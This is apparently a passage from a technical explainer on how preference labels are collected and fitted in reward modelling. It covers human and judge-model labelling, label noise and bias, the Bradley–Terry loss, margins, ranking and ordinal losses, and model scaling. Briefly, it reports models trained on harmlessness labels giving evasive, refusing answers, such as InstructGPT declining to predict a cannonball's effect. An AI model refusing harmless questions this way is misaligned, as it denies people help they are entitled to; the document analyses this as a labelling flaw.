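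Suppose five raters give −2, −2, −1, +1 and +3, where negative numbers favour the first response. The filter keeps −2, −2 and −1, which average about −1.7 and round to −2. The final label means that the first response is clearly better, and it doesn't show that two of the five raters preferred the second.

Agreement is much lower when nobody removes the outliers. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) calculated the same statistic from individual raters' labels and got 0.389 for HelpSteer2, an earlier NVIDIA dataset, and 0.268 for MultiPref, another dataset. In MultiPref, raters favoured different responses in about 39% of pairs, not counting pairs where everyone's preference was slight. *HelpSteer2* (2024) reports a kappa of 0.706 for its own helpfulness ratings, after the researchers and their labelling company excluded about half of the annotations. Filtering probably explains much of the difference,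 but perhaps not all of it, because the figures come from different questions and labels. Filtering removes careless answers, but also careful ones from people who want something different.

The strength of a preference also seems to depend on which company supplies the raters. Scale AI's raters, who labelled the general, science and code questions, mostly chose "better". Raters from another company, Translated, labelled the multilingual questions and more often chose "slightly better". Wang, Zeng and colleagues suggest that the companies may have trained their raters differently, or that the multilingual prompts were easier and the responses closer in quality. If training is the reason, a reward model trained on these strength ratings would partly learn each company's rating habits.

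Raters' written reasons offer some check on whether they follow their instructions. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) used a language model to classify the reasons in an earlier dataset and found that 90.1% mentioned qualities close to those in the guidelines, while 5.9% mentioned style and 1.4% agreement with the user. The researchers take this as a sign that their guidance worked. It's weaker evidence than it looks, because a rater swayed by confident phrasing may still write that the response was more accurate.

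### How a judge model labels a pair

In 2022, Anthropic replaced some of its raters with a language model. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), people supplied 135,296 comparisons for helpfulness, and a model supplied all 182,831 comparisons for harmlessness. Lee and colleagues, at Google, then tested judge models directly against human labels on summaries and dialogue. The approach is known as reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). In the Google version, labelling goes as follows:

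1. **Write the standard.** The developer describes what makes a response better, either in one sentence or in detailed instructions like those for human raters.
2. **Build the prompt.** The instructions come first, then the text and the two responses, numbered 1 and 2. The prompt ends just where the verdict should go.
3. **Read the probabilities.** The developer takes the probabilities that the judge model gives to "1" and "2" as the next token and rescales them to add up to one. If they are 0.45 and 0.15, the rescaled values are 0.75 and 0.25.
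4. **Swap the responses and repeat.** The developer averages the two results for each response.
5. **Use the average as the label.** A response with an average of 0.7 gets a *soft label* of 0.7 instead of being recorded as the outright winner. The reward model then learns to predict a 70% chance that it is preferred.

The judge sees each pair in both orders because position influences judge models. Google's largest judge, PaLM 2 L, chose the same position in both orders for 18% of pairs, nearly always the first. The smallest, PaLM 2 XS, did so for 56% of pairs, nearly always the second. If a judge gives 0.8 to whichever response comes first, response A gets 0.8 in one order and 0.2 in the other. These scores average to 0.5, so a verdict based only on position becomes a tie.

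Anthropic's standard was a list of 16 principles, and the system drew one at random for each comparison. One was to choose the response that a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would be more likely to give. The researchers chose the principles informally. They found that using several made the reward model more robust than using the same one every time.

They also found that soft labels worked much better than recording only the winner, probably because the judge's probabilities were fairly well calibrated: verdicts given a probability of 0.8 were right about 80% of the time. The probabilities were no longer well calibrated when the judge reasoned in writing before answering. Its reasoning usually ended by favoring one response, and the probabilities were then close to 0 or 1. The researchers therefore limited the probabilities to between 0.4 and 0.6. Without the limit, the trained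 policy gave more extreme responses.

Having Google's judge model write out its reasoning slightly raised its agreement with human labels on summaries, from 76.1% to 77.5% when the instructions were short. Adding eight examples of good verdicts to detailed instructions lowered agreement from 77.4% to 69.8%.

### How well judge labels match people, and what they cost

With the best prompt for each task, Google's judge agreed with human labels on 78.0% of comparisons for summaries, 69.1% for helpfulness and 72.1% for harmlessness. Smaller judges did worse on summaries, at 73.8% and 62.7%. Lee and colleagues conclude that the judge did well, since people are estimated to agree on 73–77% of such summary pairs. That makes the judge look better than it should, because the researchers tested the judge only on summary pairs where the human rater had been highly confident, and those were presumably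 easier.

The trained policies provide better evidence. For summaries, people preferred the policy trained with judge labels to the starting model 71% of the time, compared with 73% for the policy trained with human labels. When people compared the two trained policies directly, they were evenly split. For harmlessness, 88% of the judge-trained policy's responses were rated harmless, compared with 76% for the human-trained policy. Yet on all three tasks, reward models trained on judge labels were 2 to 8 percentage points less accurate at predicting human preferences than those trained on human labels. Evidently a reward model can match people's choices less often and still be just as useful for training, at least on short summaries and simple conversations.

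Judge models are less dependable on other tasks. *HRLAIF* (2024) found that a judge model's labels matched people's well on some categories of prompt but had notable shortcomings on others. Wang, Zeng and colleagues say they know of no evidence on how well a language model can replace specialist raters. They point out that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring human specialists in 2025, despite having the strongest models.

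More recent judges often write a critique of both responses before giving a verdict, so researchers can check their reasons too. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared such critiques with the reasons raters wrote for HelpSteer3. Even when the verdict matched the human label, the critique was flawed in 26% of cases for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In one example, the judge correctly preferred an answer about the French Revolution, but it praised the answer's structure and said both answers were factually correct. The human rater had found factual errors in the rejected answer.

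With only two possible verdicts, a judge can easily be right for the wrong reason, so its agreement rate may overstate how well it will do on unfamiliar pairs. However, the measure used for critiques is strict, because it counts a critique as flawed if it doesn't resemble the rater's, even if the judge noticed a real problem the rater missed. Both judges are also older models, and the exact percentages may not hold for their successors.

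The main argument for judge models is cost. In 2023, Lee and colleagues estimated that judge labels were more than ten times cheaper than human ones. An average HelpSteer3 comparison has about 6,000 characters, or 1,500 tokens, so a judge that sees it in both orders reads about 3,000 tokens. At the prices listed in the 2026 study, this costs roughly 0.6 cents with GPT-5 mini ($2 per million tokens) and 4.5 cents with Gemini 2.5 Pro ($15 per million), plus the cost of any written reasoning. Lambert describes a contract for human labels worth about $500,000 as small.

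### Clicks and checked answers

Companies can also collect labels from their users. ChatGPT sometimes shows two responses and asks which is better, and image generators such as Midjourney offer several pictures and record which one the user picks. Other products have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Lambert says some companies train on this data while others use it only to evaluate their models.

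A user knows what they meant by the prompt, whereas the InstructGPT contractors had to guess. But users get no instructions or screening, and they may choose a response without reading closely. Lambert shows a pair that ChatGPT gave him in which the two responses said almost the same thing, so OpenAI would have learned very little from his choice. He credits John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, with asking whether the person who wrote a prompt should label the responses. That person may prefer the response that agrees with them.

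A thumbs-up rates one response without comparing it to another. Developers can train the policy directly on these ratings with a method designed for single judgements, such as Kahneman–Tversky optimisation. They could also pair a liked response with a disliked one, but if the two answered different prompts, the difference in ratings might only mean that one prompt was harder.

When a program can check an answer, it can label the comparison without relying on a person's or a model's opinion. For example, it can mark a correct solution to a mathematics problem as preferred over an incorrect one. When a prompt sets an explicit rule, as in the goldfish poem, a few lines of code can confirm that the preferred response followed it. Such labels contain almost no random mistakes, but they cover only what the program checks. A correct solution with a muddled explanation is preferred over a clear one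 with an error in the last line, and two correct solutions produce no label.

### Random and systematic error

An error is random if it is as likely to favour one kind of response as another, as when a tired rater clicks the wrong button. An error is systematic if it keeps favouring the same kind, as when raters consistently choose the more confident answer. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) writes the two as

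*R*<sub>human</sub>(*x*) = *R*\*(*x*) + ε and *R*<sub>AI</sub>(*x*) = *R*\*(*x*) + δ(*x*),

where *R*\*(*x*) is the true quality of response *x*. The term ε is random noise that averages zero, and δ(*x*) is a fixed bias that depends on the response, such as a preference for long answers.

More labels reduce the effect of ε. Averaging *n* independent judgements divides the typical size of the noise by the square root of *n*, so four times as many labels halve it. If each rater is right 84% of the time, as in the InstructGPT calculation, a majority of three is right about 93% of the time and a majority of five about 97%. A reward model can also learn from a single label per pair, because the wrong labels mostly cancel out across similar pairs, such as a thousand that each set a correct answer against an incorrect one.

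Collecting more labels does not reduce the judge's bias, δ(*x*). If a judge model prefers long answers, a reward model will learn that preference more precisely from a million of its labels than from a thousand.

Human labels can also be systematically wrong, sometimes because of the instructions, so the survey's division between random error in people and bias in models is too simple. When InstructGPT was asked what happens if a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that nobody could accurately predict the result. Ouyang and colleagues suspect this was partly because their instructions told raters to reward humility about uncertain claims. Anthropic had a similar problem when it asked raters simply to choose the more harmless response. *Constitutional AI* says this probably produced a lot of data favouring evasive answers, since refusing to discuss a subject is perfectly harmless.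 For later evaluations, the researchers told raters to prefer a thoughtful answer to an evasive one when both were harmless.

Agreement rates don't reveal this kind of error. Raters who all follow the same bad instruction will agree with each other more, and a judge model that always picks the longer response is perfectly consistent. A kappa of 0.89 shows that the remaining labels are consistent, but it doesn't show whether they share a bias.

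Developers can sometimes design the labelling to cancel a known bias. Showing responses in random order does this for position bias. In HelpSteer3, the average label was −0.003 on a scale from −3 to +3, so neither position had a noticeable advantage overall. Drawing from 16 principles may also cancel the quirks of any one wording, though it can't remove a bias that all 16 share.

Otherwise developers need some labels from a source without the bias, even if only a few. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) describes recent theoretical work on combining many biased judge labels with a few good human ones, with guarantees about when the human preferences can be recovered. Pooling the two kinds may not be enough. Lee and colleagues trained a reward model on both, and the resulting policy beat the starting model 71% of the time, compared with 74% for human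 labels alone. The difference wasn't statistically significant.

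## The loss that fits scores to comparisons

To fit scores to labels, developers need a formula that converts two items' scores into the probability that a rater prefers one item to the other. Most use the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 as a way to rank items from paired comparisons.

### From strengths to a score gap

The model gives every item *i* a positive strength *s<sub>i</sub>*. The probability that *i* beats *j* is its share of their combined strength:

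*P*(*i* beats *j*) = *s<sub>i</sub>* / (*s<sub>i</sub>* + *s<sub>j</sub>*).

An item with strength 3 therefore beats an item with strength 1 three times in four.

A neural network can output any number, including a negative one, so developers treat its output *r* as the logarithm of the strength, which means *s* = *e<sup>r</sup>*. Substituting this into the formula and dividing the top and bottom by *e* to the power *r<sub>i</sub>* gives

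*P*(*i* beats *j*) = 1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−(*r<sub>i</sub>* − *r<sub>j</sub>*)</sup>) = σ(*r<sub>i</sub>* − *r<sub>j</sub>*).

Here σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 when the two scores are equal. The formula uses only the difference between the scores.

Suppose one response scores 1.2 and another 0.4. Their strengths are about 3.32 and 1.49, so the model predicts that raters will prefer the first response 3.32 / (3.32 + 1.49) ≈ 69% of the time. The sigmoid of the score gap, σ(0.8), is also about 0.69.

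The gap is also the logarithm of the odds. A gap of 0.8 means odds of about 2.2 to 1, and every extra 2.3 multiplies the odds by ten. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings gives an estimate of each player's chance of winning.

The formula assumes that raters choose almost at random when two items are close in quality and almost always agree when the items are far apart. Lambert calls this a useful approximation that often works well.

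### The loss and its gradient

A good set of scores makes the labels that raters actually gave as probable as possible. The probability of the whole dataset is the product of the probabilities of its labels, which is a vanishingly small number when there are thousands of them. Developers therefore take the logarithm, which turns the product into a sum, and reverse its sign so that smaller is better. The result is the *negative log-likelihood*. For one comparison, it is

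loss = −ln σ(*r*<sub>preferred</sub> − *r*<sub>rejected</sub>).

For the responses that scored 1.2 and 0.4, the loss is −ln 0.69 = 0.37 if the rater preferred the first. If the rater preferred the second, which the model gave a probability of only 0.31, the loss is −ln 0.31 = 1.17. A model that gives both responses the same score has a loss of ln 2, or 0.69, whichever one the rater preferred. This loss matches the probability of 0.69 above only by coincidence.

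The logarithm affects which scores fit best. Suppose one reward model gives probabilities of 0.98 and 0.06 to two labels, and another gives 0.5 to both. The first has the higher average probability, 0.52 against 0.50. But it makes the two labels together much less likely, 0.06 against 0.25, because it gave one of them a probability of only 0.06. Lambert notes that, in general, maximising the average probability and maximising the average log-probability are different objectives.

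Training lowers the loss by following its *gradient*, the rate at which the loss changes as each number in the network changes. If the model gave the label probability *P*, the derivative of the loss is −(1 − *P*) with respect to the preferred score and 1 − *P* with respect to the rejected score. A training step therefore pushes the preferred score up and the rejected score down with equal force, 1 − *P*.

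| Preferred score minus rejected score | Probability given to the label | Loss | Push on each score |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.05 | 3.05 | 0.95 |
| −0.8 | 0.31 | 1.17 | 0.69 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 0.69 | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 6 | 0.998 | 0.002 | 0.002 |

A pair changes the model less the further the preferred response already scores above the other, and it has almost no effect once that gap is wide. Most of the adjustment therefore comes from pairs that the model ranks wrongly or scores almost equally.

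Training can change the scores only by changing the network's weights. In a typical reward model for text, the last layer computes the score as a weighted sum of features. A single comparison changes each of those weights in proportion to 1 − *P* times the difference between the two responses on the corresponding feature. If both responses are equally polite, the comparison doesn't change the weight on politeness.

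If every label on a pair favours the same response, widening the gap between the two scores always lowers the loss a little more, so the formula sets no limit on the gap. Conflicting labels limit it. Suppose ten raters compare A with B and eight prefer A. Each of those eight labels pushes the gap wider with force 1 − *P*, where *P* is the predicted probability that A wins, and each of the other two pushes it back with force *P*. The forces cancel when 8(1 − *P*) = 2*P*, which gives *P* = 0.8, the same as the fraction of raters who chose A. The fitted gap is then ln 4, or about 1.39.

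Most pairs in a text dataset have only one label, so conflicting evidence has to come from similar pairs with opposite results. Without enough of these, a large network can memorise its labels and widen the gaps between scores indefinitely. Developers usually guard against this by training on the data only once. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its chatbot, says that longer training could lead to overfitting. Christiano and colleagues instead held back about 37% of the comparisons and penalised large weights, adjusting the penalty to keep the loss on the held-back comparisons between 1.1 and 1.5 times the loss on the rest.

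Noisy labels also limit how low the loss should go. If raters pick the better response 84% of the time on every pair, as in the earlier calculation from InstructGPT's agreement rate, then even a reward model that gives the better response exactly that probability has an average loss of 0.44. A much lower loss on the training data would mean that the network had started to memorise the raters' mistakes.

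### Three items on one scale

A reward model gives every item its own score, so it can rank two items that no rater compared. Suppose A beats B in 8 of 10 comparisons and B beats C in 6 of 10. The odds are 4 to 1 for A over B and 1.5 to 1 for B over C. The score gap between A and C is the sum of the other two gaps, and adding gaps multiplies the odds, so the model predicts odds of 6 to 1 for A over C, a probability of 6/7, or about 0.86.

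If C's score is 0, then B's is ln 1.5 = 0.41 and A's is ln 6 = 1.79. The prediction for A and C follows entirely from the assumption that one scale describes all three items. Raters who compared A and C directly might disagree with the prediction, and some patterns of preference don't fit any set of scores.

Setting C to 0 was arbitrary. If C scored 100, B 100.41 and A 101.79, every gap would stay the same, and so would every probability and the loss. For any constant *c*,

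(*r<sub>i</sub>* + *c*) − (*r<sub>j</sub>* + *c*) = *r<sub>i</sub>* − *r<sub>j</sub>*.

Comparisons don't determine where zero should be, so a negative score doesn't mean that an item is bad. Adding the same constant to every score can still affect a policy's behaviour when the policy influences how long a run lasts.

Raters of text usually compare responses to the same prompt, so a reward model could add 5 to the score of every response to one prompt and subtract 3 from the score of every response to another without changing its loss. If a poem scores 2 and an answer to a tax question scores 1, no label directly supports the conclusion that the poem is better.

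The spread of the scores, however, depends on how consistently raters choose. Doubling every score would widen the gap from 0.8 to 1.6 and raise the predicted probability from 0.69 to 0.83. If raters chose the first response 69% of the time, this would increase the loss.

Developers can pick a zero point by convention. Ouyang and colleagues shifted InstructGPT's scores so that the example answers their contractors wrote averaged zero.

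Developers can also add separate labels for each response. Meta's raters marked the responses in each safety comparison as safe or unsafe, and in 35% of the pairs both were unsafe. A comparison alone doesn't record this, because it only shows which response the rater preferred. For the safety reward model, *Llama 2* describes an additional loss that trains the model to separate safe responses from unsafe ones. This mainly made zero a clearer dividing line between the two. The share of unsafe responses with a score below zero rose from 73.0% to 90.4%, while accuracy on comparisons rose only from 63.7% to 64.5%.

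### Clips, ties and random answers

For clips, Christiano and colleagues apply the Bradley–Terry model to the totals of the step scores:

*P*(clip 1 preferred) = exp(Σ*r*<sub>1</sub>) / [exp(Σ*r*<sub>1</sub>) + exp(Σ*r*<sub>2</sub>)],

where Σ*r*<sub>1</sub> is the sum of the step scores in clip 1. For example, one clip might have three steps that score 0.5, 0.4 and −0.1, for a total of 0.8. Another might score 0.3, −0.2 and 0.1, for a total of 0.2. The gap is 0.6, and the predicted probability that a rater prefers the first clip is 0.65.

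The sum gives every step the same weight. Christiano and colleagues note that this could mean the rater doesn't care when things happen within the clip, and that discounting would also have been reasonable. Equal weighting also means that the gradient pushes every step score in a clip equally. If a clip of a robot running well and then stumbling loses the comparison, training lowers the scores of the good steps along with the stumble. The network can learn to tell them apart only from other clips in which similar running appears without a stumble.

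To include ties, the researchers replace the single winner with a label μ, the share of the preference that goes to clip 1. It is 1 if clip 1 wins, 0 if clip 2 wins and 0.5 for a tie. The loss becomes

loss = −μ ln *P* − (1 − μ) ln(1 − *P*),

and the push on the gap is μ − *P*. With *P* at 0.65, a win for clip 1 widens the gap with a force of 0.35, while a tie narrows it with a force of 0.15. A tie therefore pulls two scores together, and the loss is lowest when they are equal. Ties were fairly common in the Atari experiments with synthetic labels, because neither clip had earned any points. The researchers say these labels were still informative as long as there weren't too many.

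The same formula accepts any label between 0 and 1, such as the soft labels from a judge model. In *Weak Human Preference Supervision For Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Cao, Wong and Lin (2020) used it with labels that show how strongly the rater prefers one clip to the other. They report higher rewards on simulated robots than with labels limited to 0, 0.5 and 1.

The labels in that experiment came from a program, though. It set each label's strength by how much reward the better clip had earned relative to other clips, and ignored how far behind the worse clip was. Two excellent clips that were almost equal could get a label near 1, while a mediocre clip that easily beat a terrible one got a label not far above 0.5. The experiment shows that the loss can use graded labels, but it's weak evidence about graded judgements from people.

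Christiano and colleagues made one more change, which was to assume that raters answer at random 10% of the time. Half of those random answers favour each clip, so the predicted probability becomes

0.9 × *P* + 0.05.

In the example, the adjustment lowers the probability from 0.65 to 0.63. It matters more for lopsided pairs. Under the plain Bradley–Terry model, the chance of a wrong answer falls towards zero as the gap between scores grows, but real raters sometimes press the wrong button however obvious the answer is. The researchers wanted an error rate that never disappears, so the adjustment keeps the predicted probability between 0.05 and 0.95.

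Suppose a rater presses the wrong button on a pair whose scores differ by 10. The plain loss is 10, and the label pushes the scores with a force of almost 1, the maximum. With the error term, the loss is 3.0 and the push is less than 0.001, so the label has almost no effect. But the formula can't distinguish a careless rater from a reward model that is confidently wrong, so correct labels will also barely move scores that are wrong by 10.

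Christiano and colleagues list the error term among the changes that helped in early experiments, but they didn't remove it in the tests where they took out other parts one by one. The standard loss for text omits it.

### Grouping all the pairs from one prompt

Researchers have modified the text loss in many ways, but according to Lambert none of the changes has become standard. The InstructGPT version handles rankings, where *K* responses to one prompt give *K*(*K* − 1)/2 pairs. Ouyang and colleagues first shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, but the reward model overfitted after a single pass because each response appears in *K* − 1 pairs. With nine responses per prompt, one pass trains the network on each response eight times.

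They then kept all the pairs from one prompt together and averaged their losses:

loss = −[2 / (*K*(*K* − 1))] × Σ ln σ(*r*<sub>preferred</sub> − *r*<sub>rejected</sub>),

where the sum runs over every pair from the prompt. The network scores each response once, computes all the gaps from those scores, and makes one update.

Suppose a rater ranks four responses A, B, C and D, from best to worst, and all four currently score zero. Each of the six pairs pushes the winner's score up and the loser's score down with a force of 0.5. A wins three pairs, so its average push over the six pairs is 1.5/6, or 0.25 upwards. B wins two and loses one, so its average push is 0.5/6, or about 0.08 upwards. C gets a downward push of about 0.08, and D gets one of 0.25. A single update therefore puts all four responses in order.

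Grouping also saves computation, since 36 pairs require only nine passes through the network. Ouyang and colleagues report that the reward model no longer overfitted and that its accuracy and loss on held-out data were much better. They give no figures, so the size of the improvement isn't clear.

Dividing by the number of pairs also stops long rankings from dominating. Lambert points out that a prompt with nine responses would otherwise count six times as much as one with four. The drawback is that ranking nine responses takes a rater more work than ranking four, but both rankings get the same weight in the loss.

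### Adding a margin for strong preferences

A rater who calls a response "significantly better" gives more information than one who calls it "slightly better", but the standard loss treats the two labels identically. Meta's researchers added a margin *m* to the loss for Llama 2:

loss = −ln σ(*r*<sub>preferred</sub> − *r*<sub>rejected</sub> − *m*).

The margin depends on the rater's answer on a four-point scale. The researchers tried a small version, with margins of 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0, and a large version, with margins of 3, 2, 1 and 0.

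With a margin, the gap between the scores must be wider before the push fades. For a gap of 0.8 in the right direction, the push is 0.31 without a margin, 0.55 with a margin of 1, and 0.90 with a margin of 3. At a margin of 3, the gap would have to reach 3.8 before the push fell back to 0.31. Pairs with a strong preference therefore keep moving the scores apart long after the model has them in the right order.

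The researchers compared the versions on held-back helpfulness comparisons. The table gives the percentage of pairs that each reward model ranked correctly.

| Rater's answer | No margin | Small margin | Large margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 79.1 | 80.4 | 80.7 |
| Better | 66.9 | 67.3 | 67.5 |
| Slightly better | 59.8 | 60.4 | 60.5 |
| Negligibly better or unsure | 54.5 | 55.0 | 54.3 |
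| All pairs | 62.5 | 63.0 | 62.9 |

The gains are largest on the clearest pairs, which *Llama 2* describes as mattering most for improving the chatbot, but they are small even there. The large margin slightly lowered accuracy on the closest pairs, and overall accuracy rose by half a point at most.

The margin also split the scores into two clusters, one high and one low, and the larger margin made the split more pronounced. *Llama 2* raises this as a concern because reinforcement learning algorithms can be sensitive to how rewards are distributed. Subtracting *m* in the loss also means that the score gap no longer equals the log odds that a rater prefers the higher-scoring response, so σ of the gap overstates how often people would choose it.

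Meta removed the margin for Llama 3. Lambert says the team saw diminishing improvements from it after scaling up. One possible explanation is that raters agree more often about large differences than about small ones, so with enough data the standard loss produces wider score gaps for pairs with large differences, even without a margin.

*Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance* (2024) proposes setting the margin automatically from the confidence of the reward, so that raters don't have to supply strength ratings. It reports better accuracy and better results on later tasks. It also concludes that the margin should be large enough for the model to separate good responses from bad ones, but not so large that the model exaggerates subtle differences.

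### Fitting a whole ranking at once

Splitting a ranking into pairs treats the pairs as if raters had judged each one separately. The Plackett–Luce model gives a probability to the complete order instead. It imagines the rater choosing the best response from the full set, then the best of those that remain, and so on. At every stage, the chance of choosing a response is its share of the remaining strength:

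*P*(ranking) = Π<sub>*k*</sub> [exp(*r<sub>k</sub>*) / Σ<sub>*j* ≥ *k*</sub> exp(*r<sub>j</sub>*)],

where *r<sub>k</sub>* is the score of the response in place *k* and Π means that the terms are multiplied together. The loss is again the negative logarithm.

Items A, B and C from earlier had strengths of 6, 1.5 and 1. The chance that A comes first is 6/8.5, or 0.71. B then beats C with probability 1.5/2.5, or 0.6. The order A, B, C therefore has a probability of 0.42 and a loss of 0.86. With only two items, the formula reduces to Bradley–Terry.

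The pairwise loss treats the three pairs as independent, which implies a 14% chance of a circular result, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, or the reverse. A single ranking can't contain a circle, so the pairwise loss assigns some probability to results that never occur, while Plackett–Luce assigns them none.

Plackett–Luce makes a stronger assumption in return. Suppose responses A and B are nearly identical, C is quite different, and all three have equal strength. Plackett–Luce gives C a one-in-three chance of coming first, but a rater who sees only two kinds of answer might put C first half the time. This situation isn't unusual, because responses sampled from one language model are often near-copies of each other.

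*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (2023) studies both ways of learning a reward and evaluates a reward model by how well a policy trained on it performs. Lambert reports that the early open models Starling 7B and 34B used the ranking loss. These models show that the ranking loss works in practice, but showing that it works better than grouped pairs would require training on the same rankings with both losses.

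### Predicting a distribution over ratings

With all of these losses, the reward model gives each response a single number. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) has the reward model output a probability for each rating from 1 to 9 instead. The researchers get these probabilities from the language model without adding a layer. They prompt it to rate a response, and they rescale its next-token probabilities for the digits 1 to 9, as Google's researchers did with "1" and "2" for their judge model.

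The probability that the preferred response wins is the chance that its rating is higher than the other's, if each rating comes from its own distribution:

*P*(preferred wins) = Σ<sub>*a*</sub> *p*<sub>preferred</sub>(*a*) × Σ<sub>*b* < *a*</sub> *p*<sub>rejected</sub>(*b*).

Suppose the model gives the preferred response a 60% chance of a 7 and a 40% chance of a 5, and the rejected response an even chance of a 5 or a 3. A 7 always wins and a 5 wins half the time, so the preferred response wins with probability 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8, and the loss is 0.22. In the remaining cases both get a 5, which the formula doesn't count as a win. The score used for reinforcement learning is the average rating, which is 6.2 for the preferred response and 4.0 for the other. Using only the most likely rating lowered performance by 8.7% to 17.5%, mainly because it produced many ties.

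Predicting a probability distribution over scores, instead of a single score, lets a reward model represent uncertainty about a response's quality. A response that divides raters could have one cluster of probability around 3 and another around 8, whereas a single score could only fall somewhere in the middle. Bradley–Terry is a special case of the continuous version of this method, in which each response's quality follows a bell-like curve (a Gumbel distribution) with a fixed shape and a position given by the score.

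The researchers also want a rating to reflect absolute quality, so that a 7 means a good response. Comparisons alone don't guarantee this, because the probability of a win would still be 0.8 if every rating in the example went up by one. When the researchers tested the model on 100 good and 100 bad responses, it generally rated the good ones above 5 and the bad ones below 5. This is probably because a language model has already learned from ordinary text that higher ratings mean better things.

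To anchor the scale more firmly, the researchers labelled responses as bad, normal or good, and changed the loss to favour ratings of 1–3 for bad responses, 4–6 for normal ones and 7–9 for good ones. Good responses then mostly scored 7 or more, and bad ones 3 or less.

The most direct evidence for the ordinal loss comes from training the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with each loss. Bradley–Terry did worse than the ordinal loss by 1.1% to 2.1% on every benchmark. A second experiment used a smaller Qwen model and included the margin loss. When this model was trained on a mixture of role-play and general data, its overall scores on a test of role-playing responses were 66.3 with Bradley–Terry, 67.9 with the margin loss, 68.1 with the ordinal loss and 70.2 with the ordinal loss and quality labels. Without those labels, the ordinal loss scored only slightly higher than the much simpler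 margin loss, and its plain pairwise accuracy was lower, at 74.4% against 75.3%.

In that experiment, the quality labels contributed more than the ordinal formula did, but they are extra information that Bradley–Terry did not use. The labels also need to be accurate. On the general benchmarks, where an AI system supplied most of the labels and people made only simple corrections, adding them changed the overall average by between −0.3 and +0.7 points. The researchers suspect that label errors explain why the labels did not help more.

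The average calibration error, the mismatch between confidence and accuracy, fell from 26.7 percentage points for the untrained model to 10.6 with the ordinal loss and 5.2 once quality labels were added. This comparison didn't include a Bradley–Terry reward model, so it is unclear whether the ordinal loss caused the improvement or whether training on the same comparisons with the standard loss would have achieved it too.

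## From network output to training reward

The Bradley–Terry loss needs one score per response, but a language model outputs a probability for every token it could write next. Developers get a single score by changing the model's last layer. They usually rescale this score and subtract a penalty before a reinforcement learning algorithm uses it.

### One number from a language model

At each token, a language model computes an internal state, a list of numbers that summarises the text so far. A mid-sized model's state contains several thousand numbers. The last layer normally converts the state into predictions for the next token. To make a reward model, developers replace it with a linear layer that has a single output:

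*r* = *w*<sub>1</sub>*h*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub>*h*<sub>2</sub> + … + *w<sub>n</sub>h<sub>n</sub>* + *b*.

Each *h* is a number in the state, each *w* is a weight that training adjusts, and *b* is a constant that cancels when the loss compares two responses.

In the standard design in Lambert's *Reward Modeling*, the model computes the score only from its state at the last token, which is usually an end-of-text marker. The model processes text from left to right, so the state at each token depends only on that token and the ones before it, and only the last state can depend on the whole response.

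The new layer often starts with random weights, as it did in *Skywork-Reward* (2024), so its first scores are meaningless. Training adjusts this layer and usually the rest of the network too. The network already represents many features of language, and the comparisons mainly teach it which of them raters care about.

Christiano and colleagues trained their 2017 reward networks from scratch. They used a small network with two layers of 64 units for the simulated robots, and a larger one that took in the last four frames of the game for Atari. Both networks output a score at every step. A text reward model could also output a number at every token, but the standard loss trains only the last one, so the earlier numbers have no clear meaning.

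### Choosing a starting model and a training length

Base models of similar size can produce reward models of very different quality. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) used Meta's Llama 3 models as the baseline, because they were the default choice, and found that the best alternatives beat them by up to about 14%. Models from the Qwen2.5 and Gemma-2 families were consistently better. But this ranking doesn't hold for every dataset and model generation. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) trained two models with 8 billion parameters on the same comparisons, and the one based on Llama 3.1 averaged 85.8 on seven benchmarks, compared with 79.3 for the one based on Qwen3.

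Most developers go through the comparisons only once, to avoid overfitting. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that a second pass improved accuracy in some configurations, but a third brought no strong benefit in any. The learning rate, which sets how much the weights change at each update, also affected the scores. With the same starting model and data, three learning rates gave averages of 55.6, 57.2 and 60.0 after one pass. In 2017, by contrast, Christiano and colleagues trained the Atari reward model for 200 passes over its first comparisons before starting reinforcement learning, because a policy trained on an untrained reward model's scores may learn bad behaviour that it can't later unlearn.

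### What larger models and more comparisons buy

The largest public experiment on scale comes from Alibaba's Qwen team. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, took 15 million pairs of answers from the question-and-answer site StackExchange and treated the answer with more net votes as the preferred one. They trained models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters in a single pass. The results depended on the kind of test:

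- **Answers with planted flaws**, such as factual errors or irrelevant content. All three models kept improving as they saw more data.
- **Answers that a program or answer key can check**, such as code and mathematics. The smallest model didn't improve on any of these tests, the middle one improved slightly on two, and the largest improved on all of them.
- **Answers that people or a judge model compared by preference.** More data didn't help at any size, and the largest model was no better than the middle one.

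The researchers think the third result is partly about style. Early in training, the model was right on 82% of pairs where the preferred answer was longer, but only 57% where it was shorter. Accuracy then rose on the pairs with shorter preferred answers and stayed about the same on the others, so the model was relying less on length. A model that stops favouring long answers can lose accuracy on a test whose labels favour them. Once the researchers adjusted for length and formatting, the largest model beat the middle one on most of the preference tests. More data still didn't help, and the researchers have no firm explanation for that.

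Training on forum votes can also prepare a model for later training on a smaller set of ordinary comparisons. This made the 72-billion-parameter model better at telling correct code from incorrect code, but the benefit shrank as the second dataset grew. With about 7,000 comparisons, training on forum votes first raised accuracy from 70.5% to 78.8%. With 100,000 it raised accuracy from 75.0% to 79.5%, and with 800,000 only from 82.3% to 82.4%.

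Liu and colleagues put more effort into cleaning the data, keeping 26 million of 40 million public comparisons. People checked a small part, language models used those examples as a guide to label more pairs, and reward models filtered the rest. The table shows how models of different sizes performed after training on the cleaned data.

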